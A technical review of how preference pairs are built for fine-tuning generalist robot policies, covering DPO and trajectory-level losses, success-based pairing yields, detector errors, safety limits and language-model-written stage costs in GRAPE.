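# Where preference pairs come from when aligning generalist robot policies

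## What a preference pair tells a robot policy

A generalist robot policy is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", into robot movements. Developers pretrain it on recordings of many tasks so that it has some competence at new ones. Most such policies today are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers build by taking a vision-language model, a network that already relates pictures to text, and extending it to output actions. Well-known examples are OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, and the π0 family.

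That competence is rarely enough for a particular kitchen or assembly bench, so engineers fine-tune the policy for that setting. One way is to use preference pairs, each of which consists of two behaviours for the same task and starting state, with a label that marks the better one as the winner and the other as the loser. The label is a single bit, and what a policy can learn from it depends on how the pair was produced and on the loss function that turns the bit into parameter changes.

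### Imitation and the failures it leaves out

A rollout is one attempt at a task, written as a sequence $o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_T, a_T$ of observations and actions under an instruction $q$. Many policies choose several actions at a time. *PrT-Flow* (2026) describes a setup in which the policy predicts a chunk of consecutive actions, the robot executes the first few, and the policy then plans again from the latest observations.

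The standard way to adapt a policy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People steer the robot through the task, and the training procedure makes the recorded actions more probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{\text{demonstrations}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, q)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\theta$ its parameters. Failed rollouts do not belong in this sum, because adding one would make the actions that led to the failure more probable. Flipping the sign for failures does not work either, because the loss could then fall without limit as the probability of the failed actions went to zero, and nothing in the loss would determine which actions should replace them.

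*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) attributes the poor performance of VLAs on unfamiliar tasks to this reliance on successful examples. It adds that demonstrators had different aims (speed, caution or just completing the task), which are mixed in the recordings without labels. Interactive correction only partly solves the problem. In DAgger, a person corrects the robot and the corrections join the training set. *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failure in DAgger only triggers the correction. The failed actions are not used for training.

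Wu and colleagues also measured how much those failed actions help training, on a task in which a two-armed robot packs cosmetics. After one round of fine-tuning on good actions only, the policy succeeded in 90% of attempts from familiar object positions and 75% from regions the original demonstrations had not covered. With a loss that also used the bad actions, the success rates were 94% and 91%. This is one task on one robot, but it is plausible that knowing what to avoid helps most where no demonstration lies nearby.

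### From a comparison to a loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the usual way to train on pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it for language models, where $x$ is a prompt and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing answers. The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

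$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ gives 0.5 for equal scores and approaches 1 as the winner's lead grows.

It is less obvious for robots than for text what the score should measure. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) takes up an objection from earlier work on human preferences: if reward comes only on reaching the goal, two failed attempts earn the same. The model then gives each an equal chance of being preferred, even when one robot moved towards the goal and the other away from it, which is not how people judge. *RoDiF* therefore scores an action by its advantage, which is how much better the action is than expected from that state.

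Before DPO, engineers would fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then run reinforcement learning to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalises distance from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, and $\beta$ sets the price of that distance. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy is the reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

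$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is out of the question. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

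Both answers have the same prompt and hence the same $Z(x)$, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference of the rewards, so the intractable term drops out. Now put the trainable policy in place of the ideal one, and let $h(y)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer above its value under the reference policy. What remains is the margin $m$ and a loss that is simple to compute:

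$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad m = \beta\,\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

Each update raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, both in proportion to $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ is large while the policy orders the pair wrongly and shrinks once the order is right.

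### One label for a whole rollout

Zhang and colleagues carried this over to robots by putting a whole rollout where the answer had been. They call the result trajectory-wise preference optimization (TPO). The probability of a rollout is a product over its steps, so its logarithm is a sum, and the margin becomes

$$m = \beta \left( \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_t \mid o^w_t, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_t \mid o^w_t, q)} - \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_t \mid o^l_t, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_t \mid o^l_t, q)} \right)$$

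Training doesn't require a model of the physics, because the probability that the world responds to an action in a given way is the same under both policies and cancels within each ratio.

*GRAPE* writes the normalising term as a function of the rollout, but the term is a sum over all possible rollouts, so it can depend only on the instruction and the starting state, which those rollouts share. The two members of a pair must therefore share both, and *GRAPE* does specify a common initial state. Suppose instead that the winner began with the cup beside the gripper and the loser with the cup at the far edge of the table. The two normalising terms would then differ by an unknown amount that reflects how hard each start was. The loss omits this difference, so training attributes the effect of an easy start to the winner's actions.

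For the closed form to carry over exactly, the same actions from the same starting state must also always produce the same result. If a grasp holds or slips by chance, the label partly rewards luck.

Even a clean pair doesn't identify which action decided the outcome, and TPO multiplies every step of both sums by the same gradient weight. If the loser reached for the cup correctly for forty steps and then closed its gripper too early, TPO makes all forty reaching actions less probable along with the bad one. Some of this effect cancels out. If the winner opened with the same movements under the same images, the upward and downward pushes cancel there, and over many pairs good reaching will appear in both winners and losers. Fewer pairs provide less of this averaging, and the real-robot preference set in *GRAPE* held 30 rollouts from 15 tasks.

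Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *STARE-VLA*, call this credit-assignment ambiguity. They also note that a success-or-failure label loses information, because it cannot rank two rollouts that both got halfway. Vatsa and colleagues explicitly accept the spreading. They assume that each step of the winner is likely to be better than the corresponding step of the loser, and they apply the logistic loss to each step separately instead of once to the sum. However, the two robots are usually in different states by step forty, and they are certain to share a state only at the first step.

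### A worked pair

As an illustration, let $\beta$ be 0.1 and let each rollout have 50 actions. At the start of training, the policy equals its reference, so the margin is 0, and the modelled probability that the winner is better and the gradient weight are both 0.5.

After some updates the winner's log-likelihood has risen by 5 nats (units of the natural logarithm) and the loser's has fallen by 5. The winning rollout is now $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as before. This sounds drastic, but spread evenly it makes each of the 50 actions only about 10% more probable. The margin is

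$$m = 0.1 \times \big(5 - (-5)\big) = 1$$

At a margin of 1, the modelled preference is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ and the gradient weight has dropped to $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$. The pair still pushes the policy in the same direction, at roughly half its initial strength. If the policy had moved the opposite way, to a margin of −1, the weight would be 0.73. Pairs that contradict the policy therefore get the largest weights, and mislabelled pairs are often among them.

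Implementations differ in how they combine the steps, which changes these numbers a good deal. Xu and colleagues divide each sum by the number of steps, so the same 5 nats become 0.1 per step, the margin shrinks to 0.02, and the modelled preference is barely above one half. A value of $\beta$ from another project therefore means little without knowing how that project combines the steps.

The margin also doesn't show whether the winner has become more likely. If the winner's log-likelihood falls by 5 nats and the loser's by 15, the margin is again exactly 1. The loss can therefore be the same for a policy that has learned the good behaviour and for one that is making both behaviours less likely, the bad one faster.

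### Policies without a ready likelihood

This all assumes that the log-probability of an action is easy to compute. It is for OpenVLA, which picks actions from a finite set of tokens, as a language model does. Diffusion and flow-matching policies, including the π0 family, instead turn random noise into an action chunk over several steps, and the exact probability of a given chunk takes a lot of computation to find.

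The common way round is to use the training error as a stand-in. During flow-matching training, the procedure mixes a recorded chunk $a$ with noise $\epsilon$ and asks the network for the direction $a - \epsilon$ that leads from the noise to the chunk. A small squared error suggests a chunk that the policy would readily produce. Writing $\ell$ for this error averaged over noise samples and mixing ratios, Wu and colleagues replace the log-ratio term $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ by

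$$\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\ell_{\text{ref}}(s,a) - \ell_\theta(s,a)\big)$$

where $s$ is the robot's current input. A chunk thus scores well if the fine-tuned policy reproduces it with less error than the reference policy does.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DEFLECT*, motivate this substitute with a bound on the log-likelihood, but the gap in that bound depends on the parameters, and they do not claim to recover the true DPO margin. They estimate the error from a single random draw, which they reuse for both chunks and both policies so that much of the noise cancels. Averaging the error over a π0.5 chunk of 50 steps and 7 action dimensions, instead of summing it, divides the margin by 350.

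An earlier method for diffusion policies, *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024), also uses an approximated objective. Vatsa and colleagues argue that such approximations bias the estimate. They instead multiply the probabilities of all the denoising steps, each a simple Gaussian, which requires handling the whole denoising chain for every action.

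Flow-matching policies can also fail badly while the margin stays positive. When Wu and colleagues trained on the cosmetics task with the plain DPO loss, the gap between winner and loser stayed positive throughout, yet the winner's score sank to the order of −100. The policy had moved far from the behaviour it was supposed to learn, and success fell to 13% from familiar positions and 5% from unfamiliar ones. Zhu and colleagues found much the same on Kinetix, a set of simulated control tasks. Their policy reached 86.8% before preference training, 89.2% after training with their full method, and 15.1% after training without the method's SFT term.

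Practitioners therefore add a term that fixes the absolute level. Zhu and colleagues keep the SFT loss and give the preference term a weight of 0.1 or less. Wu and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the score of either member of the pair moves away from zero, because an SFT term alone was not enough in their test. DPO with SFT succeeded in 87% and 70% of attempts, slightly less often than SFT without preferences.

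### Three choices behind every pair

Anyone building a set of preference pairs has to decide where the behaviours come from, who or what ranks them, and how long a stretch each label covers. The works discussed so far differ considerably in these choices, as does *PreferenceFlow* (2026), which uses pairs to train a scoring model that steers a frozen policy while it generates actions.

| Work | Behaviours | Source of the order | Unit |
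|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Rollouts of the policy itself | A score that combines task success, costs written by a language model and the policy's own likelihood | Whole rollout |
| Vatsa and colleagues | Two rollouts of a diffusion policy | A person's comparison | Whole rollout, with a loss for each step |
| Xu and colleagues | Successful and failed rollouts | Success, refined by a rule-based cost for each stage | Segment, such as the grasp |
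| Wu and colleagues | The policy's error and a person's correction | The person's decision to intervene | Action chunk |
| *PreferenceFlow* | A person's intervention and a chunk sampled from the policy | The fact of the intervention | Action chunk |
| Zhu and colleagues | Two chunks from the frozen reference policy, one given a later camera image | The time of the image | Action chunk |

In the last row, Zhu and colleagues rank two action chunks without executing either one to observe the result. They want the robot to cope with the delay between seeing and acting, so they label the chunk computed from the later image as better. They acknowledge that this label will not be right for every pair.

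The experiments appear to disagree about how long the compared unit should be. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 real-robot tasks with ten attempts each and obtained 50.3% with TPO, which compares whole rollouts, and 39.3% with DPO on step-by-step preferences. Wu and colleagues report the reverse on four two-armed tasks, where their chunk-level method beat TPO by 3 to 7 percentage points on every task with either of two base policies. In simulation, Xu and colleagues obtained 51.6% with stage-level pairs on OpenVLA and 43.9% with *GRAPE*, which compares whole rollouts. On π0.5, stage-level pairs reached 60.5%, while *GRAPE* reached 53.6%, below the 57.1% of plain SFT.

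Each of these comparisons changes more than the unit. The method of Wu and colleagues also uses a different loss, and their TPO baseline had to skip some states in each rollout because of memory limits. Xu and colleagues add a stage cost to the margin. The most likely explanation for the differing results is that a short unit helps when the source of the preference can judge a short stretch of behavior. A person who takes over at the moment of an error provides that judgment, but success at the end of a rollout does not show which steps were good, even if the rollout is cut into single steps.

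## Pairing successful rollouts with failed ones

Success at the end of a rollout is a coarse label, but it is usually the easiest to get. Simulated benchmarks compute it automatically, and on a real robot a person can often see it at a glance, for example by checking whether a carrot is on the plate. An engineer can therefore make preference pairs from the policy's own attempts by matching one that succeeded with one that failed.

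### The procedure

1. Pick a task and fix its starting state.
2. Run the policy $N$ times from that state.
3. Label each rollout as a success or a failure.
4. Pair a success with a failure. If all $N$ rollouts ended the same way, skip this state.
5. Fine-tune the policy on the pairs.
6. Collect new rollouts with the fine-tuned policy and repeat.

The attempts in step 2 have to differ, so the policy must sample its actions. If it always took the most probable action in a simulator without randomness, all $N$ rollouts would be identical. Restoring the initial state is trivial in simulation. On a real robot, a person has to put the objects back, which takes robot time, and some objects, such as a dropped egg, can't be restored.

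The last step matters because the pairs contain mistakes made by the policy that produced them, and the fine-tuned policy may make different ones. Zhang and colleagues collected five rollouts per task, trained for one epoch and sampled again. However, they ranked the rollouts by their combined score, not by success alone. On SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks that imitate real robot set-ups, success averaged 43.1% after one round, 44.8% after two and 44.9% after three.

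### Which tasks yield a pair

Suppose the policy succeeds with probability $p$ from a given start, and the $N$ attempts are independent. All of them succeed with probability $p^N$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. In either case there is nothing to contrast, so the share of tasks that yield a pair is

$$Y = 1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

An engineer can also keep sampling until both outcomes have occurred, which takes $\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$ rollouts on average.

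| Success rate $p$ | Yield with 5 rollouts | Yield with 20 rollouts | Average rollouts until both outcomes occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 100 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 20 |
| 28% | 80% | 99.9% | 4 |
| 50% | 94% | over 99.9% | 3 |
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 20 |
| 99.7% | 1.5% | 6% | 333 |

The 28% row is realistic for a policy that needs improvement. Zhang and colleagues' policy succeeded in 27.5% of attempts in one of their simulated tests before preference training.

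Five rollouts work well for tasks of medium difficulty but badly for the tasks where an engineer most wants improvement. If the policy never solves a task, it yields no pairs for that task, however many rollouts it attempts. Success labels can make occasional successes more frequent, but the policy needs demonstrations or some other source of competence before it first succeeds.

Strong policies almost always succeed on some of the easier benchmarks, which leaves few failures to pair with successes. *dVLA-RL* (2026) reports an average success rate of 99.7% on LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tabletop tasks. At that rate, five rollouts from the same start include both a success and a failure for only about one start in 67. The remaining failures may still matter a great deal in a product, but finding them this way takes many rollouts.

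The tasks that do yield pairs also yield different numbers of them. Five rollouts at success rate $p$ contain on average $20\,p(1-p)$ success-failure pairs, or 5 at a success rate of 50% and 0.95 at 5%. A dataset that includes every pair therefore gives the task with 50% success about five times the weight of the task with 5% success. Taking at most one pair per start reduces the ratio to about four.

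The formula also overestimates the yield of a real dataset, because $p$ varies between starts. If a task's success rate averages 28%, but is 5% from half of its starts and 51% from the other half, the yield is 58% instead of the 80% predicted from the average. In the extreme case, the policy always succeeds with the cup on the left and always fails with the cup on the right. Its average success rate is 50%, but same-start sampling yields no pairs. Pairing successes on the left with failures on the right would fill the dataset, but the rollouts in each pair would no longer share a start.

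Some methods use the rollouts that pairing discards. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) describes KTO, a loss from work on language models that learns from single outputs marked desirable or undesirable, so a start with five failures can still contribute. *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores failed rollouts by their progress, measured against successful rollouts from the same batch. Two failures can then receive different scores, but the batch needs at least one success. *Failing Forward* (2026) instead uses information from failures to guide the policy as it runs, and reports a rise from 96.9% to 98.4% on LIBERO with π0.5.

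### Who decides what counts as success

In simulation, a rollout succeeds if the positions and contacts of objects satisfy a rule, for example that the pot is on the stove. The simulator applies the rule without perceptual error, but whoever writes the rule still has to decide when to check it.

Benchmarks commonly stop a rollout the first time the success rule holds. In a stove-placement task, *PermVLA* (2026) let three policies continue past that point from the same simulator state. One policy repeatedly reached the goal state and lost it, and finally left the pot on its side. This is a single scene selected from earlier evaluations, but it shows how a rollout with an unstable placement can become a winner. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) is stricter and checks the rule when the episode ends. Xu and colleagues' stage rules are similarly strict, requiring that the robot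 has released the object and that the object stays in the goal region.

The time limit also affects which rollouts count as failures. According to *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), the default limits in a common LIBERO implementation are just above the length of the longest training demonstration, with as few as 15 spare steps on the long tasks. A rollout in which the policy drops the pot, picks it up again and finishes 20 steps late counts as a failure. Using that rollout as the loser of a pair would teach the policy to avoid the recovery as well as the drop. The study doubled the limits for its evaluation, to 1,040 steps on the long tasks, and anyone who builds pairs from LIBERO rollouts should consider doing the same.

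On a real robot, a person usually decides whether a rollout succeeded. Zhang and colleagues set a different criterion for each kind of task: the object is at its target location, the target has fallen over, or the robot has pressed the right button. A person can also notice that milk spilled on the way, but the spill affects the label only if the criterion covers spills.

When there are too many rollouts for people to watch, a learned detector can classify each one as a success or failure from the camera images. Some detectors are small classifiers trained for one task, while others are general video models. All of them make mistakes, and the error rate per rollout doesn't reliably predict the error rate per pair.

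### What detector errors do to the pairs

Suppose 20% of rollouts succeed, and the detector accepts 5% of failures (false positives) and rejects 10% of successes (false negatives). Out of 1,000 rollouts, 200 succeed and 800 fail. The detector accepts 180 of the successes and 40 of the failures, so 40 of the 220 possible winners, or 18%, are failures. Only 20 of the 780 possible losers, or 2.6%, are successes.

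If every start has the same success rate and the engineer draws both members of a pair at random, the pairs divide as follows:

| Winner is really a | Loser is really a | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | 79.7% |
| Failure | Failure | 17.7% |
| Success | Success | 2.1% |
| Failure | Success | 0.5% |

The detector labels 94% of rollouts correctly, yet one pair in five is bad. Most of the bad pairs contain two failed rollouts, and under 1% are reversed.

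If the detector mistakes a failed rollout for a success and it is paired with another failure, training still pushes the policy towards whatever the accepted rollout did. When the detector's errors are random, these pushes go in many directions and partly cancel. But if the camera regularly makes a cup beside the coaster look like a cup on it, the pushes add up and the policy learns to put cups beside coasters.

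With the same detector, a larger share of the winners are actually failures when the task is harder. At a true success rate of 5%, slightly more than half are. On a task that the policy never solves, every winner is a failure, yet five rollouts still produce a pair from 23% of starts. Someone who only counted pairs would wrongly conclude that the detector had solved the yield problem. On an easy task with a 95% success rate, the errors are mostly among the losers, two thirds of which are actually successes.

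False positives cause most of the bad pairs in the 20% example, and fewer rollouts are accepted than rejected. If a person reviews only the 220 accepted rollouts and removes the 40 failures, the share of bad pairs falls from 20% to 2.6%. The remaining bad pairs all compare one success with another.

### What a correct label leaves out

Even a perfect success detector doesn't measure how the robot reached the goal. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked simulated rollouts against physical limits, including 200 newtons of contact force, 5 mm of movement for an object outside the task, and 15 degrees of tilt for a carried object. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO attempts, yet 18% to 28% of their rollouts broke at least one limit. On RoboCasa-365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful rollouts did. Pairing rollouts by success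 alone could make any successful rollout that broke a limit the preferred one.

The exact rates depend on where Fan and colleagues drew the limits, and they warn that the simulator computes contact forces imprecisely. In a small test on a real arm, though, 4 of 26 successful rollouts were also unsafe. More training for success doesn't obviously help. The policy from *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which was trained directly to maximise expected task success, succeeded in 97.1% of LIBERO attempts and stayed within the limits in 78.2%, about the same as policies trained by imitation. Zhang and colleagues show one real-robot case in which a policy they had tuned for task completion put a box into a pot but hit an obstacle on the way.

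Success labels cannot correct this when both rollouts succeed, so Fan and colleagues ranked successes by safety. They made 607 pairs from 1,600 rollouts of π0.5 on one LIBERO suite. Each pair has a safe and an unsafe success from the same initial state. DPO on these pairs raised the share of safe rollouts from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. At a success rate of 99.5%, the 1,600 rollouts would contain about eight failures, so success labels could have supplied very few pairs from the same data.

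Pairing rollouts by success also ignores chance. One way of grasping a cup might hold 60% of the time and another 40%. If an engineer runs each once and makes a pair only when exactly one holds, the better grasp is preferred with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ and the worse one with probability $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. About 31% of the pairs therefore favour the worse grasp, although every success label is correct. A large set of pairs will still train the policy toward the better grasp on balance, but a set of a few dozen may not.

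Near misses and hopeless attempts also get the same label. A near miss is the more informative losing example if training can locate the error, but under TPO it also contains more good behaviour for the policy to unlearn. The decisive moment can be very short. Fan and colleagues found that when a LIBERO rollout exceeded a force limit, the longest stretch above the limit typically lasted one control step.

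### Results with success-based pairs

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, fine-tuned OpenVLA on a simulated pick-and-place task with the TPO loss. They derived the preferences from a sparse reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for placing it. This reward is slightly more informative than a success label, because a failed rollout that includes a grasp ranks above one that doesn't. Proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps collecting rollouts as the policy changes, did better in their comparison, which used two random seeds per method.

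Liu and colleagues suggest that the sparse reward distinguishes too little between rollouts, and that situations arise during execution that the fixed dataset doesn't contain. The experiment does not distinguish between these two hypotheses.

They also note that contrasting rollouts from the same initial state are hard to obtain, but do not say whether their own pairs shared one. The likely obstacle was a shortage of contrasting outcomes, which the yield formula predicts for a weak policy. The simulator was probably not the cause, since the same study started whole groups of rollouts from a common state for another algorithm.

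Xu and colleagues report results for two policies. Their whole-rollout baseline pairs successful rollouts with failed ones under the same instruction. On ManiSkill3, another simulated benchmark, they used 50 such pairs after SFT on 100 rollouts. The table gives average success over four tasks per benchmark. The last column shows existing online reinforcement-learning methods. For OpenVLA, this is the PPO method of Liu and colleagues.

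| Policy and benchmark | SFT | SFT, then success-based pairs | Online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.7% | 43.9% | 92.5% |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 15.0% | 18.0% | 70.5% |
| π0.5, SimplerEnv | 57.1% | 53.6% | 79.6% |
| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 25.6% | 22.6% | 80.1% |

The pairs changed these averages little. Even if each task had its own 300 test episodes, the standard error of a difference between two averages would be 1.5 to 2 percentage points, so each change is roughly one to two standard errors. Each model did move in the same direction on both benchmarks, with OpenVLA gaining and π0.5 losing. Zhang and colleagues also found success alone a weak basis for choosing pairs. It led to 34.6% average success, compared with 43.1% when they used their full score.

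Online reinforcement learning needed far more interaction to gain its large lead. In the study by Liu and colleagues, PPO took about 400,000 simulator steps to overtake the best SFT policy on unseen objects and tables, and about 42 hours on one high-end GPU to converge. Fifty pairs require at most 100 rollouts, not counting the work of finding them. On a physical robot, where 400,000 steps are seldom practical, the relevant comparison is between pairs and more demonstrations, but none of these experiments compares the two at equal effort.

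Labelling whole rollouts cannot fully explain why π0.5 grasped objects less often after preference training. On SimplerEnv, its SFT version grasped the object in 86% of attempts and completed the task in 57%, so about two thirds of its failures contained a successful grasp. Pairs that mark those rollouts as losers also discourage the grasp, and the grasp rate fell to 79% after training on them. But it also fell, to 80%, with the stage-level pairs of Xu and colleagues, which compare grasps with grasps and should not penalize good ones. Another possible cause is the approximate likelihood that preference training needs for flow-matching policies such as π0.5, since OpenVLA, which has an exact likelihood, grasped more often after training on either kind of pair.

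## Scoring rollouts with costs written by a language model

When all five rollouts from the same start fail, success labels can't be used to form a preference pair. A graded score could still rank the rollouts, for instance by how close the gripper came to the carrot. Writing such a score by hand for every task takes time and expertise, so Zhang and colleagues have a language model write most of it. They add the generated costs to task success and the policy's own likelihood.

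### From an instruction to stage costs

For the real-robot experiments, the procedure had five steps:

1. Hamster, a vision-language model, receives the instruction and an image of the starting scene. It divides the task into stages, such as grasping the grape, moving it to the plate and placing it there, and proposes points that separate them.
2. The researchers use those points to cut each recorded rollout into stages.
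3. Image models find keypoints, which are 3D points on objects, such as the centre of the grape. Zhang and colleagues used Grounded-SAM, which outlines objects named in a text prompt, or combined the segmentation model SAM with the image model DINOv2.
4. GPT-4o writes one or more cost functions for each stage as short pieces of Python code. Each function takes the position of the gripper and the keypoints, and returns a number. Lower is better.
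5. A program runs these functions on every rollout and combines the results.

The prompt for GPT-4o contains a worked example (putting a carrot on a plate) and some rules. Grasping must be a separate stage, and GPT-4o should avoid costs on the path when the object is soft, such as a towel. The prompt includes the task and an image but no rollout, so the same cost functions can score every attempt at that task, and labeling more attempts takes little extra work. Most of the effort goes into running the robot and tuning the tolerances. Zhang and colleagues tuned them by hand, which they acknowledge can introduce subjective bias.

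Staged keypoint costs came from *ReKep* (Huang and colleagues, 2024), in which a robot uses them to plan its movements while it performs the task. Zhang and colleagues object that this adds computation at run time. They use the costs only to rank finished rollouts, so the fine-tuned policy runs without keypoints or cost functions.

### From stage costs to one number

Each cost has a tolerance $\tau$, below which it doesn't count, and a weight $w$. The cost of stage $i$ is the weighted sum of the excesses:

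$$C_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, \max\big(0,\; c_{ij} - \tau_{ij}\big)$$

Suppose the gripper closes 3 cm from the centre of the grape, the tolerance is 2 cm and the weight is 10 per metre. The excess is 0.01 m, which adds 0.1 to the cost of the grasping stage.

The stage costs are then combined into what Zhang and colleagues call the external reward:

$$R_{\text{ext}} = \prod_{i=1}^{S} e^{-C_i} = e^{-(C_1 + \cdots + C_S)}$$

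They chose a product over a plain sum because a bad early stage usually spoils the later ones. However, a product of exponentials depends only on the total cost, as the right-hand side shows. A cost of 1 lowers $R_{\text{ext}}$ by the same factor whether it arises in the first stage or the last, and ranking rollouts by $R_{\text{ext}}$ alone gives the same order as ranking by summed cost.

The exponential changes the spacing between scores. $R_{\text{ext}}$ is 1 for a rollout with no cost, 0.61 for a total cost of 0.5, 0.37 for a cost of 1 and 0.007 for a cost of 5. Two poor rollouts with costs of 5 and 8 therefore differ barely at all in what $R_{\text{ext}}$ contributes when it is added to another term.

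The full score is

$$R = 0.01\, R_{\text{self}} + 0.01\, R_{\text{ext}} + 2\, I_{\text{success}}$$

where $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 for a successful rollout and 0 for a failed one, and $R_{\text{self}}$ is the log-likelihood of the whole rollout under the policy that produced it:

$$R_{\text{self}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, q)$$

The likelihood term follows work on self-rewarding vision-language models, in which a model helps to score its own outputs. Zhang and colleagues argue that rollouts should be judged by both an external score and the policy's own likelihood. This assumes that the policy assigns higher likelihood to its actions when it behaves well. The assumption is reasonable up to a point, because SFT raises the likelihood of actions that resemble successful demonstrations, but a policy can also repeat the same mistake with high likelihood every time.

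The main text and the appendix describe the last step differently. The main text pairs each of the top $m$ rollouts for a task with each of the bottom $m$, which gives $m^2$ pairs per task. In the appendix, which gives the experimental settings, the best of five rollouts is the winner and the worst is the loser, so $m = 1$. Pairing the best with the worst gives the largest difference in score, and it produces a pair even when all five rollouts failed.

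### When a failure outranks a success

The weights decide how much each term matters, so it is worth putting numbers into the formula. Here are two invented rollouts from the same starting state:

| Rollout | Outcome | $R_{\text{self}}$ | $R_{\text{ext}}$ | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | −450 | 0.2 | −4.5 + 0.002 + 2 = −2.498 |
| B | Failure | −240 | 0.6 | −2.4 + 0.006 + 0 = −2.394 |

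B has a higher score than A. If B has the highest score of the five rollouts and A the lowest, B becomes the winner, and TPO makes B's failed behaviour more probable and A's successful behaviour less probable.

Success is worth 2 points, as much as 200 nats of log-likelihood. Log-likelihood can outweigh success because a rollout contains many tokens. An OpenVLA action consists of seven tokens whose log-probabilities add up, according to the project page for VLA-RL, a reinforcement-learning method by Lu, Zhang and colleagues. A rollout of 100 actions therefore has 700 tokens. If A and B both have that length, A's tokens have a typical probability of 0.53 and B's of 0.71. A failed rollout of this length scores higher than an equally long successful one once its tokens are about a third more probable.

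Rollout length also affects the score, because $R_{\text{self}}$ is a sum that becomes more negative with each action. Suppose each action has a log-likelihood of −3 nats. If a simulator stops a rollout as soon as the task is complete, a success after 30 actions has a log-likelihood of −90, and a failure that runs to a limit of 100 actions has −300. The likelihood term then adds 2.1 points to the success's lead. On a real robot, an operator might stop a failed attempt after 20 actions because the robot has knocked over the milk. That failure scores −0.6 and, because it is shorter, ranks above a success of 100 actions, which scores −3 + 2 = −1. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of actions would remove this effect, although the term would then need a new weight.

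The generated costs, by contrast, have too little effect on the total. As long as the weights $w$ are not negative, $R_{\text{ext}}$ lies between 0 and 1, so it can move the total by at most 0.01. That is the same as the effect of one nat of log-likelihood and 1/200 of the effect of success. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' statement that their weights make the three terms contribute comparably.

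A term of this size could only rarely affect the choice of winner. If all five rollouts had the same outcome and their log-likelihoods were scattered at random over a range of 100 nats, the top two would be within 1 nat of each other about 5% of the time. Otherwise, the rollout with the highest likelihood would win whatever the cost functions returned.

These results follow from the printed equations, and the released code may scale the terms differently. In the instructions for that code, Zhang and colleagues repeat that the score works well when the three terms contribute comparably, and strongly recommend adjusting the cost weights and tolerances for each experiment. Under the printed formula, these adjustments can spread $R_{\text{ext}}$ more evenly between 0 and 1, but they can't raise the 0.01 limit on its contribution to the score.

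Anyone reusing the score should check how the scoring file, `maniskill2_evaluator.py`, scales each term, and print the three weighted terms for a few dozen rollouts. The collection code also writes each rollout's total score into its filename, so sorting the files by score and comparing them with the success records quickly shows whether any failed rollouts are among the highest scored.

### What each term added

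Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the score on SimplerEnv, using OpenVLA after SFT as the starting policy. They used 19 tasks in four groups: four familiar tasks, three with new objects, eight with changed object sizes or collision shapes, and four with reworded instructions. The averages below give each group equal weight.

| How the pairs were chosen | Grasp rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
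| No pairs (SFT only) | 51.4% | 29.54% |
| Score without $I_{\text{success}}$ | 54.7% | 34.36% |
| A random success and a random failure | 55.2% | 34.63% |
| Score without $R_{\text{ext}}$ | 58.9% | 36.83% |
| Score without $R_{\text{self}}$ | 62.0% | 38.56% |
| Full score | 67.3% | 43.11% |

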